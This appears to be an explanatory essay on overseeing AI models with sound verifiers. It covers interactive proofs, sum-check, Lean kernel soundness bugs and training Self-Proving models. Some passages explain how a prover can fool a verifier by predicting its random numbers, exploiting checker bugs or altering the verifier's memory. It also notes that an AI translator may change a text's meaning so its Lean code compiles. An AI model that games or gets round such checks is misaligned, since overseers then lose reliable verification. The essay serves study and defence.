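# Oversight That Catches Every Wrong Answer but Rejects Some Right Ones

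## Two guarantees of different strength

In some schemes for overseeing AI models, a trusted procedure checks the model's answers before they reach the user. The model submits an answer with evidence that it is correct. The procedure examines both, then either accepts the answer and passes it to the user or rejects it. Computer scientists call the untrusted model the prover and the trusted procedure the verifier. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, which dates from 1985 and studies how a reliable computer with limited power can check the claims of an untrusted one that is far more powerful.

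These schemes have two guarantees, one much stronger than the other. The verifier rejects a wrong answer on every input, whatever produced it, except perhaps with a small probability. It is guaranteed to accept the model's right answers only on most inputs of the kind the model was trained on. Users will therefore almost never receive a wrong answer, but will sometimes miss a right one. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) formalized this combination.

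A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, while an average-case guarantee holds for most inputs drawn from a stated distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. Benchmark scores are average-case, so they don't establish whether a particular answer is right. Gozon and Tian (2026), in *Self-Proving LLMs*, compare the user to a patient who knows that one in 100 people die of a procedure and wants to know whether they will be the one.

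### A claim small enough to check by hand

Take the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. For 212 and 159 it is 53. A prover that claims 53 also sends two whole numbers, here 1 and −1. They are its certificate, a piece of evidence that makes the answer quick to check, and they stand for the equation

$$53 = 1\cdot 212 - 1\cdot 159.$$

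The verifier first divides 212 and 159 by the claimed answer and finds no remainders, since 212 is 4 times 53 and 159 is 3 times 53. It then calculates the right-hand side of the equation and compares the result with the claim. With coefficients of 1 and −1, the two tests take two divisions and one sum. Other coefficients add two multiplications.

The check saves little work for this pair, because Euclid's method of repeated division finds 53 in two rounds. Euclid's method needs five rounds for 46 and 39, and more for many larger pairs, while the check always takes the same number of operations. Amit and colleagues require such a gap because a verifier that had to work as hard as the prover could compute the answer itself.

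| Claimed answer | Coefficients | Divides both inputs? | Value of the sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1, −1 | yes | 53 | accept |
| 1 | 1, −1 | yes | 53 | reject |
| 106 | 2, −2 | only 212 | 106 | reject |
| 53 | 2, −1 | yes | 265 | reject |

No choice of coefficients can make the equation hold if the claimed answer is 1. Since 53 divides both inputs, any sum of their multiples is also a multiple of 53, so it can't equal 1. By contrast, a prover who claims 106 can satisfy the equation with 2 and −2, but 159 divided by 106 leaves a remainder of 53 whatever the coefficients are.

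The same reasoning works for any two positive whole numbers. Suppose a positive answer $y$ passes both tests, and let $g$ be the true greatest common divisor. Because $y$ divides both inputs, it cannot be larger than $g$. It is also a sum of multiples of the inputs, so $g$ divides it, which means $y$ cannot be smaller than $g$. Hence $y = g$. This argument assumes nothing about the prover, so it holds whether the coefficients come from a language model, a saboteur with a copy of the verifier's code, or a random number generator.

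In the last row of the table, the answer is right, but the verifier rejects it because 2·212 − 159 is 265. The verifier has no list of right answers, so it can only check whether the answer and the certificate fit together.

### The definitions

Write $F(x)$ for the right answer to an input $x$, and $\langle V,P\rangle(x,y)$ for the verdict of verifier $V$ after prover $P$ has tried to prove that $y$ is the answer. Soundness is the guarantee about wrong answers. For every prover, every input and every wrong answer to that input, the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$:

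$$\forall P,\ \forall x,\ \forall y\neq F(x):\quad \Pr[\langle V,P\rangle(x,y)\ \text{accepts}]\le s.$$

The number $s$ is the soundness error. It is zero for the divisor verifier, which makes no random choices. Other verifiers choose their questions at random, so a prover with a false claim may get lucky. The probability in the formula is over the random choices of the verifier and the prover, not over the choice of input. If the soundness error is one in a thousand, then on every input, including one chosen by an adversary, an attempt to pass off a wrong answer succeeds with a probability of at most one in a thousand.

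Whenever $s$ is above zero, it limits how often a wrong answer passes but not how often a passed answer is wrong. If a prover submits only wrong answers, every answer that passes is wrong, however small $s$ is.

Completeness is the guarantee about right answers. In its classical form it asks for a single honest prover $P^{*}$ that convinces the verifier of the right answer on every input:

$$\exists P^{*}\ \forall x:\quad \Pr[\langle V,P^{*}\rangle(x,F(x))\ \text{accepts}]=1.$$

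Completeness is also a worst-case guarantee, but it concerns an ideal prover. For divisors, the honest prover is a version of Euclid's method that keeps track of the coefficients. Gozon and Tian point out that, in general, completeness establishes that an honest prover exists but not how to compute it. It also doesn't cover a prover that is almost honest. In the table, the right answer was rejected because of one wrong coefficient.

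For a trained model $M$, Amit and colleagues therefore define a weaker quantity, verifiability. Draw an input from a distribution $\mu$, let the model answer it and try to prove the answer, and ask how likely the verifier is to accept. A model has verifiability of at least $\beta$ if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\ y\sim M(x)}[\langle V,M\rangle(x,y)\ \text{accepts}]\ \ge\ \beta.$$

Verifiability applies to one model, one verifier and one input distribution, and it is not a guarantee for every input. A model with a verifiability of 95% may fail on the same 5% of inputs every time it runs.

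If the verifier is sound, verifiability implies accuracy. Accepted wrong answers contribute at most $s$ to a model's verifiability $\beta$, so the model must be right on at least a share $\beta - s$ of inputs. Accuracy does not imply verifiability, because a model can be right nearly always while proving almost none of its answers.

### Why only the verifier gets a worst-case guarantee

The divisor verifier fits in a few lines of code, and a short paragraph of algebra is enough to prove how it behaves on infinitely many pairs of numbers. Gozon and Tian describe verifiers as ordinary programs that a person writes and then proves sound by hand. Mehlhorn points out in *Certifying Algorithms* that, with conventional software, someone who understands the checker and the property it tests doesn't need to understand the program that produced the answer, and the program's owner may even keep it secret.

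The network that Amit and colleagues trained on the divisor task is small by current standards, with 6.3 million parameters, but nobody has an argument of a few lines for what it will output on each pair. As is standard for trained models, they ran it on 1,000 pairs held back from training and counted the acceptances. There are 100 million ordered pairs of numbers up to 10,000, so the test covered one in 100,000. A sample of that size estimates the overall acceptance rate to within about three percentage points for pairs drawn in the same way, but it doesn't show which of the untested pairs the model will fail on.

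So soundness depends on the component that people can analyse, and the worst that the component they cannot analyse can do is cause rejections. Where an efficient honest prover is already known, as it is for divisors, an operator (the person or organisation that runs the model and the verifier) could run that prover instead of the model and have both guarantees on every input. The trade-off is therefore of interest for tasks on which the model can do something that no known program does.

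Soundness also guarantees correctness only relative to the definition of $F$. Unlike the greatest common divisor, a request for advice on what to write to one's professor has no agreed meaning. Gozon and Tian list translating such requests into formal statements as a separate problem that proof systems do not address.

### Three causes of a rejection

A verifier can reject an answer for three reasons. The answer may be wrong, as 1 and 106 are. It may be right, but this particular prover failed to prove it, as happened when 53 came with 2 and −1 instead of one of its many valid certificates, such as 4 and −5 or −2 and 3. Or it may be right, but the verifier accepts no proof of it from any prover.

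Every correct answer has a proof that the divisor verifier accepts, since suitable coefficients exist for every pair of positive whole numbers. A small change can make the verifier reject correct answers. Suppose a programmer simplifies the input format by making the verifier refuse negative coefficients. The new verifier is as sound as the old one, because it accepts nothing that the old one rejected. But with coefficients of zero or more, the sum for 212 and 159 is either 0 or at least 159. It can never be 53, which is the right answer, so no prover, however capable, can get that answer accepted. Tightening a verifier in this way never makes it less sound, and even a useless verifier that rejects everything has a soundness error of zero.

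The cause of a rejection matters because each cause has a different remedy. If the model failed to find a proof, a second attempt or more training may help. Neither will help if the verifier cannot accept any proof of the right answer, in which case someone has to change the verifier and prove again that it is sound. If the answer was wrong, the rejection was correct.

The verdict alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose a prover sends the coefficients 2 and −1 twice, first claiming that the answer is 1 and then that it is 53. Both numbers divide 212 and 159, but neither equals 2 × 212 − 159 = 265. The verifier therefore rejects both claims at the same test, even though 53 is correct. A claimed number that does not divide both inputs is wrong whatever the certificate, but a failed equation shows only that this certificate does not support this answer.

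Rejecting a right answer is a false rejection, whether the answer lacks a proof or no verifier would accept one. When $s$ is zero, the share of inputs that end in a false rejection equals the model's accuracy minus its verifiability.

### An older relative: the algorithm that may answer "don't know"

Complexity theorists faced the same choice long before anyone applied it to trained models. Many important problems are NP-complete, and most researchers expect that no fast algorithm solves such a problem correctly on every input. From the 1970s on, theorists looked instead for algorithms that do well on typical inputs, and had to define "well". *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) sets out two definitions.

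An errorless heuristic outputs, on every input that the distribution can produce, either the right answer or a failure symbol $\bot$, which stands for "don't know". It may output the failure symbol on at most a small share $\delta$ of inputs:

$$\forall x:\ A(x)\in\{F(x),\bot\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}[A(x)=\bot]\le\delta.$$

A heuristic that may err has to meet a single condition,

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[A(x)\neq F(x)]\le\delta.$$

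Both are right on at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs, so an accuracy score might not separate them. A user would notice the difference on the remaining inputs. For 212 and 159, an errorless heuristic prints 53 or reports failure. A heuristic without the errorless guarantee might print 1, and nothing in the output would mark it as a mistake.

One way to build an errorless heuristic is to take an algorithm that is always right and usually fast but extremely slow on rare inputs, stop it after a fixed number of steps, and print $\bot$ if it has not finished. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that this construction is fully general. A problem has an always-correct algorithm that is efficient on average, in their technical sense, exactly when it has an errorless heuristic whose share of failures can be made arbitrarily small, with a running time that grows polynomially as the share shrinks.

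They also treat errorless heuristics that toss coins. On any input, such an algorithm may give a wrong answer with a probability of up to one quarter over its own coin tosses. Like the soundness error, this error comes from the coin tosses and never from an unlucky choice of input. To reduce it, one can run the algorithm many times, report "don't know" if more than a third of the runs do, and otherwise take the majority of the remaining answers. The chance of a wrong report then falls exponentially with the number of runs.

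A model behind a sound verifier fits this old definition. If $s=0$ and the output is $\bot$ whenever the verifier rejects, the two together form an errorless heuristic whose failure rate is one minus the model's verifiability. In the older theory, a single algorithm detects its own failures, whereas here the verifier detects them, so the model can be as unreliable as any heuristic that errs.

Turning an error-prone heuristic into an errorless one is the difficult step. The reverse is trivial: replace each "don't know" with a guess, which for a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. No general method for the difficult direction was known when Hirahara and Santhanam (2022) studied it in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*. They considered a kind of checker, a program that puts questions to an untrusted program and then outputs an answer or $\bot$. The checker must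 meet two guarantees of different strength. If the untrusted program is correct, the checker must give the right answer on most inputs from the distribution. On every input, whatever the untrusted program does, the checker may output a wrong answer only with small probability. Hirahara and Santhanam proved that, for NP-complete problems and checkers that fix all their questions in advance, such checkers exist if and only if there is a general way to turn error-prone heuristics into errorless ones.

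Theory so far offers an operator little help in strengthening the weaker guarantee from success on most inputs to success on all of them. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on NP. Suppose every problem in the hierarchy had efficient errorless heuristics for every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. It remains open whether efficient algorithms for all inputs would follow. From that assumption, researchers can derive an algorithm that takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps on all inputs of length $n$, which is only slightly better than exhaustive search.

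## How a verifier can catch every wrong answer

Sound verifiers work in one of two ways. Some ask for a certificate and check it by a fixed rule, as the divisor verifier does. Others ask the prover random questions, so a prover with a false claim cannot prepare its replies.

### Checking a certificate

Suppose a prover claims that some setting of the yes-or-no variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. It sends the setting as a certificate, and the verifier substitutes it into the formula and checks whether the formula is true. If no setting makes the formula true, every certificate fails, so the soundness error is zero. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that allow such a check NP. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the class in which every true claim has a proof that the verifier accepts, and no false claim has one.

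Proof assistants apply the same idea to mathematics in general. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people and AI models write theorems and their proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of Lean's logic. It makes no random choices and does not do the hard part, which is searching for proofs.

Such a certificate can be enormous. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs a run in which one independently written kernel checked the exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

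Some claims may have no short certificate. To show that no setting of a formula's variables makes it true, a prover could list every setting with its result, but a formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ settings. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, note that in any proof system some of these certificates must be too long to check quickly, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

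### Asking questions at random

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are the same, apart from their labels, if relabelling the points of one produces the other. That relabelling is then a certificate that they are the same. There is no such obvious certificate that two graphs are different, because every possible relabelling would have to fail, and two graphs with 20 points each have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ of them.

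Gozon and Tian describe a protocol that avoids this search. In each round:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier chose.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the reply is wrong.

For example, two graphs might each have four points and three lines, with the lines forming a chain in one graph and all meeting at one point in the other. An honest prover looks for a point with three lines, so it always replies correctly, however the verifier shuffles the labels.

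Now suppose that a prover makes the same claim about two chains that differ only in their labels. A randomly relabelled chain looks the same whichever of the two the verifier started from, so the message contains no information about the coin. Any reply is right with a probability of exactly 1/2, and more computing power does not help. If the verifier repeats the round $k$ times with new random choices, then

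$$\Pr[\text{the false claim passes all } k \text{ rounds}]=\frac{1}{2^{k}}.$$

After ten rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is about one in 1,000, and after 20 it is less than one in a million. These figures are for a single attempt, so a prover that may resubmit the claim has another chance of getting it accepted.

The verifier needs to use randomness. Gozon and Tian point out that if the verifier's questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could simulate the whole conversation in advance and send all its replies at once, so the protocol would be no stronger than a certificate.

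### What IP = PSPACE promises

The graph protocol relies on a special property of relabelling. The sum-check protocol, from 1990, is much more general and can show that a formula has no solution. It turns the formula into arithmetic and tests the arithmetic at random points.

The formula "$x$ or $y$" is true for three of the four settings of its variables. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial $x+y-xy$ has the same value as the formula at each setting, so its four values add up to 3. Suppose a prover claims the total is 4. The verifier does all its arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, here 101, so there are 101 possible values.

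The verifier first asks the prover for the total as a function of $x$ alone, with the cases $y=0$ and $y=1$ added together. The true function is $x+1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support the false claim that the total is 4, the prover must send a different function, such as $2x+1$, whose values add up to 4. The verifier accepts only straight lines at this step, and two different lines agree at no more than one value of $x$. It then picks a random value of $x$, say 5, where the prover's line gives 11 instead of the correct 6.

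The prover now has to defend 11. With $x$ fixed at 5, it needs a function of $y$ whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so it sends $y+5$. The true function is $5-4y$. The verifier picks a random value for $y$, say 2, and evaluates the original polynomial at $x=5$, $y=2$. The result is −3, which is 98 in this arithmetic, but the prover's function gives 7, so the verifier rejects.

A lying prover escapes detection only if one of the two random picks is a point where a false line meets the true one, which has a probability of at most 2/101. With the prime $2^{61}-1$, the probability is below one in a billion billion. Checking the four settings directly would have been easier in this example, but for 100 variables the verifier needs only about 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, though it must use a larger prime and usually has to allow curves as well as straight lines. To prove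 that a formula has no solution, the prover claims a total of zero.

Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the input), even if it needs exponential time. Because the two classes are the same, a verifier with little computing power can check answers that it could never find on its own.

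The theorem guarantees that a convincing prover exists, but that prover may need unlimited computing power, and the theorem does not show that anyone can train a model to act as one. Gozon and Tian add that the proofs consist of polynomial coefficients, which are nothing like the natural language that language models learn from. The problem must also have a formal definition. Questions of human judgment lack one, and debate is meant to work without one.

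### Provers with limited computing power

A protocol is practical for a trained model only if proving an answer takes little more computation than finding it. Computer scientists call a proof system doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is faster still, taking little longer than it needs to read the input. Woodcock and colleagues describe how a weak computer can use such a system to delegate a long calculation to a strong one and check the result without redoing it. Limiting the honest prover does not weaken soundness, which can still hold against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

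Czerner and colleagues built iSMC, a model checker with a similar division of labour. A model checker decides whether the design of a system has a stated property. Once iSMC has an answer, its prover sends its verifier a record of the main steps of the calculation, and the verifier tests the record at random points, much as in the sum-check example. In experiments that gave the prover up to 15 minutes, the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds. The soundness error was at most $2.54\times10^{-7}$, about one in four million.

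Proving took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as solving. iSMC is not doubly efficient in the strict sense, because solving can itself take exponential time, but proving adds only a small multiple of that time. The system also took on average 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, an established model checker that gives no such proof. Woodcock and colleagues found in their 2022 survey of general-purpose systems that the resources needed by the prover limited these systems to fairly small computations.

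Some protocols also rely on a limit to the liar's computing power. Gozon and Tian describe one in which a prover claims that the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover sends the verifier the colour of each point in encrypted form. The verifier picks one line at random, and the prover reveals the colours at its two ends. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must join two points of the same colour. For a graph with 100 lines, the verifier therefore has at least a 1% chance of catching a liar in each round. After 10,000 independent rounds, the liar's chance of escaping is below $e^{-100}$.

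This calculation assumes that the prover cannot change a colour after it hears the question. A prover that could make the same encrypted message reveal either of two colours would pass every round. If the encryption makes this impossible, the protocol has statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power. The graph and sum-check protocols have it too. If the encryption only makes this too slow to carry out, the protocol has computational soundness. The guarantee then covers only provers that cannot break the encryption in a realistic time, and a better attack could end it.

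### Repetition when the honest prover makes mistakes

In the graph protocol, an honest prover passes every round, but a trained model may not. Suppose the model passes a round with probability 0.9 and a liar passes with probability 0.5. The verifier then has to choose the number of rounds and the pass mark.

| Rule for acceptance | Honest prover accepted | Liar accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passes out of 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
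| 7 passes out of 10 | 99% | 17% |
| 70 passes out of 100 | over 99.99% | 0.004% |

If the verifier requires ten passes out of ten, it stops all but one liar in 1,000 but also rejects most honest provers. Lowering the pass mark to seven lets in one liar in six. Keeping the pass mark at 70% but running 100 rounds lets in nearly every honest prover and about four liars in 100,000. Over that many rounds, honest provers score close to their average of 90 and liars close to their average of 50, so a pass mark between the two separates them well.

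The rounds must be independent for this to work. If the verifier sent the same shuffled graph 100 times, a liar could repeat one guess and pass all 100 rounds half the time. For the same reason, running a deterministic verifier twice on the same certificate gains nothing.

The honest prover must also have a high pass rate on the particular input being checked. A model with an average pass rate of 90% might pass every round on 90% of inputs and no rounds on the rest, where extra rounds would not help. If the model has a 60% chance of passing each round on an input and must pass at least 70% of rounds, extra rounds reduce its chance of acceptance, from 38% with 10 rounds to less than 3% with 100.

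### When the proof is of something else

The mathematics so far assumes that the verifier checks the claim the user cares about. But a Lean file can contain a valid proof of a different statement.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns readers to run several tests before they rely on AI-written Lean code, and notes that for many of these papers nobody had yet done so systematically. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 results have Lean code, but in around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The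 kernel made no mistake, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could wrongly conclude that it did.

A written proof and its formal version can differ in a similar way. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, so the mismatch does not refute the theorem, but it means that the Lean check is no evidence for the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues note that an AI translator succeeds as soon as its code compiles, and it may change the meaning of the text to get there. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in a technical sense, harder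 than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text.

Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, but that can be a small job even when the proof is huge. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent tools then confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved, so nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines to find out what it proved.

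For software, the difficulty is often that the formal statement leaves something out. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, April 2026) describes tests on a program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The tests revealed a way to make the program stop responding. The proof was valid, but the specification did not cover this kind of failure.

### Bugs in proof checkers

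A soundness error of zero is a property of the algorithm. If the program that carries it out has a bug, the actual error can be far larger than in the random protocols, because anyone who knows about the bug can exploit it every time. A proof checker that accepts a single contradiction can be used to prove any statement, true or false, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) plays down that bug's importance because a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat, and because the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs was unaffected.

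The second bug was more serious. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Both programs accepted it because of unrelated bugs, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The nanoda developers had already fixed their bug, and the Lean team pushed a fix for the kernel one hour after receiving a report. The recommended tool offered no protection this time, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

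The prover chooses the proof, so it can look for a false one that two checkers both accept. The checkers' errors are therefore not guaranteed to be independent, unlike the rounds of the graph protocol, which are independent because the verifier makes the random choices.

The case revived an old dispute about how to build proof checkers. Lawrence Paulson, who worked on the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Older systems such as HOL Light have a kernel with a few simple rules and derive everything else outside it, where mistakes cannot lead to contradictions. Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, including Isabelle, as Paulson acknowledges. The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0 and has a section for those not yet fixed.

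Paulson also doubts that independent checkers help, and knew of no case of one catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught them all. So a second checker is worth having if it is up to date.

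Lean's developers have since proved a checker sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a kernel that the AI model Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so the result still depends partly on trusting that older program.

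Testing alone cannot guarantee that a verifier catches every wrong answer. On a public set of tests, *sonanoda*, an experimental checker entered in Lean Kernel Arena, rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. The 49 rejections are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that it would reject an invalid proof designed to get past it. The two valid proofs it failed to accept also show a drawback of requiring several checkers to agree, because a right answer then fails if any one of them rejects it.

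### The machine, the axioms and the random numbers

Even a verified kernel runs on other software. The tests that bumbledraven shared also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program uses and that the proofs assume to be correct. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, showed Lean displaying the marks of a successful check beside a few lines of nonsense. The bug was in a low-level function for handling text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

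Lean's developers try to limit such risks by running the check in several ways. They translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura argues that the Rust tools are very unlikely to share a bug with Lean's compiler and runtime. An optional mode runs all the available kernels, plus a version of the official one that stops when it detects corrupted memory. The operator still has to keep the prover away from the machine that runs the checks, because a prover that can alter the verifier's memory or verdict could get its answer accepted without a proof.

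Even a kernel with no bugs, running on a perfect machine, could accept a false theorem if Lean's logic were inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that this logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory remains consistent when infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals are added, which are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Few mathematicians worry about an inconsistency here, and the bugs of 2026 were all ordinary programming mistakes.

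Protocols that use random questions need random numbers that the prover cannot predict. In the sum-check example, suppose the prover knows in advance that the verifier will pick 5 for $x$. It sends $57x+24$ instead of $2x+1$. This line has the values 24 and 81 at 0 and 1. They add up to 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101, as the false claim requires. At 5 the line has the value 309, which leaves a remainder of 6, the true value. The prover can then answer every remaining question truthfully, and the verifier accepts a total of 4 for a formula with three solutions.

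## How a model learns to prove its own answers

Completeness guarantees that an honest prover exists, but an operator needs a trained model that acts as one. A network trained only on pairs of numbers and their greatest common divisors may be accurate, but it has never had to output coefficients. Amit and colleagues call a model Self-Proving if it answers a question and then convinces the verifier that the answer is right, and they give two methods for training one. They first posted the work in May 2024, and it appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025).

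### One model for the answer and the proof

A Self-Proving model first outputs an answer $y$ to an input $x$. The verifier may then send questions, and the same model replies to each one with the whole conversation so far as context. Training changes the model but not the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that machine-learning research has mostly used provers and verifiers as a training device. Here the verifier also checks each answer when the model is in use.

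The measure of success is verifiability, the share $\beta$ of inputs from the distribution $\mu$ on which the verifier accepts the model's answer. An operator can estimate $\beta$ without an answer key by running the verifier on fresh inputs and counting how often it accepts.

A verifiability of $\beta$ implies an accuracy of at least $\beta-s$, and a more careful count improves this bound slightly. If the model's accuracy is $a$, it answers wrongly only on a share $1-a$ of inputs, and there the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$. Therefore

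$$\beta\ \le\ a+s(1-a),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad a\ \ge\ \frac{\beta-s}{1-s}.$$

With 96% verifiability and a 1% soundness error, the simple bound guarantees 95% accuracy and the sharper one about 96%.

Amit and colleagues extend the definition to questions that have several right answers or need only an approximate one. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to some number below a billion, and the user can tolerate an error of 100. The verifier must then reject any answer that is off by more than 100, except with probability $s$, and an honest prover must be able to prove the exact answer. If an answer is off by 50, the definition requires neither acceptance nor rejection. By the same calculation, the model is close enough on at least a share $\beta-s$ of inputs.

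### Transcript Learning

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that improves some score. Calculus gives that direction, called the gradient, if the score changes smoothly with the parameters. A verifier is an arbitrary program that outputs "accept" or "reject", so nobody can differentiate it. Transcript Learning gets around this by imitation:

1. Draw an input from $\mu$ and let an honest prover convince the verifier. Record the answer, the questions and the replies as a transcript.
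2. Feed the transcript to the model and calculate the probability that the model gives to each token (unit of text) that the prover sent. Skip the verifier's questions, which the model will never have to write.
3. Adjust the parameters to make the prover's tokens more probable.

In the divisor task, the prover's part of the transcript for 212 and 159 has nine tokens. The answer 53 and the coefficients 1 and −1 each take a sign, a digit and a marker that shows which number has just ended. The model writes numbers in base 210, so 53 is a single digit. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces the whole transcript with probability $0.9^9$, or about 39%. With 0.99 per token, the probability is 91%.

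In general, if the prover's tokens are $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the model with parameters $\theta$ reproduces the transcript $\pi^*$ with probability

$$P_\theta(\pi^*)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}p_\theta(z_j\mid\text{all earlier text}),$$

and the gradient of this probability is

$$\nabla P_\theta(\pi^*)=P_\theta(\pi^*)\cdot\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla\log p_\theta(z_j\mid\text{all earlier text}).$$

Each step of Transcript Learning moves the parameters along this gradient. The factor in front of the sum makes the step tiny when the model assigns the transcript a very low probability. Standard language-model training maximizes the logarithm of the probability, which removes that factor.

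Averaged over many transcripts, these steps increase the agreement $A(\theta)$, the probability that the model's side of the dialogue exactly matches the honest prover's when both get the same questions. Agreement can't exceed verifiability, because the verifier accepts every honest transcript, but it can be much lower. If a model sends 4 and −5 for 212 and 159, the verifier accepts, but the model disagrees with an honest transcript that contains 1 and −1.

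### Where the transcripts come from

The obvious source of transcripts is an honest prover that runs in a reasonable time, but an operator who has one could use it in place of the model. Zhao and Kang (2026) answer in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)* that the model may take less compute to run once trained, because the honest prover has to handle every input, including the hardest, while the model only has to handle typical ones. That doesn't apply to greatest common divisors, which Euclid's method already computes quickly, so the divisor task only tests the training methods.

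Amit and colleagues also describe how to get transcripts without a prover, by choosing the certificate first and building the problem around it. Their example comes from cryptography, where setting up a secret key exchange can require a prime number $p$ together with the prime factors of $p-1$. Factoring a large number is hard but multiplying is easy, so one can start with the factors. For example, multiplying the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 210, and adding one gives 211. A test shows that 211 is prime, so it can be used as an input, with those four primes as its certificate. When the test fails, one picks new factors.

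This produces as much training data as anyone wants for a problem that no known program solves quickly, although a model may still not learn to solve the problem from that data. The inputs must also follow the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. Amit and colleagues warn that the generator's design biases the data, so a model may learn the generator's patterns instead of a general skill.

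### How many transcripts are enough

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning works under certain conditions. Let $C$ be the largest number of tokens in any dialogue. Let $B_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ limit how fast the logarithm of any token's probability can change as the parameters change. Suppose that some parameter setting of size less than $B_{\mathrm{Norm}}$ has an agreement of at least $1-\varepsilon/2$, and that agreement is a concave function of the parameters. Then the expected verifiability of the trained model is at least $1-\varepsilon$ after

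$$N\ \ge\ \frac{4\,C^2\,B_{\mathrm{Norm}}^2\,B_{\mathrm{Lip}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

iterations, each of which uses one transcript.

The proof treats training as gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to increase agreement. Each step adds up at most $C$ gradients, one per token, so its length before scaling by the learning rate is at most $C\cdot B_{\mathrm{Lip}}$. By a textbook theorem for concave functions, the average of the parameter settings visited falls short of the best setting by at most $B_{\mathrm{Norm}}\cdot C\cdot B_{\mathrm{Lip}}/\sqrt{N}$ in expectation. With $N$ as above, that is at most $\varepsilon/2$. The best setting is at most $\varepsilon/2$ below perfect agreement, and verifiability is at least as high as agreement, so the expected verifiability of the averaged setting is at most $\varepsilon$ below perfect.

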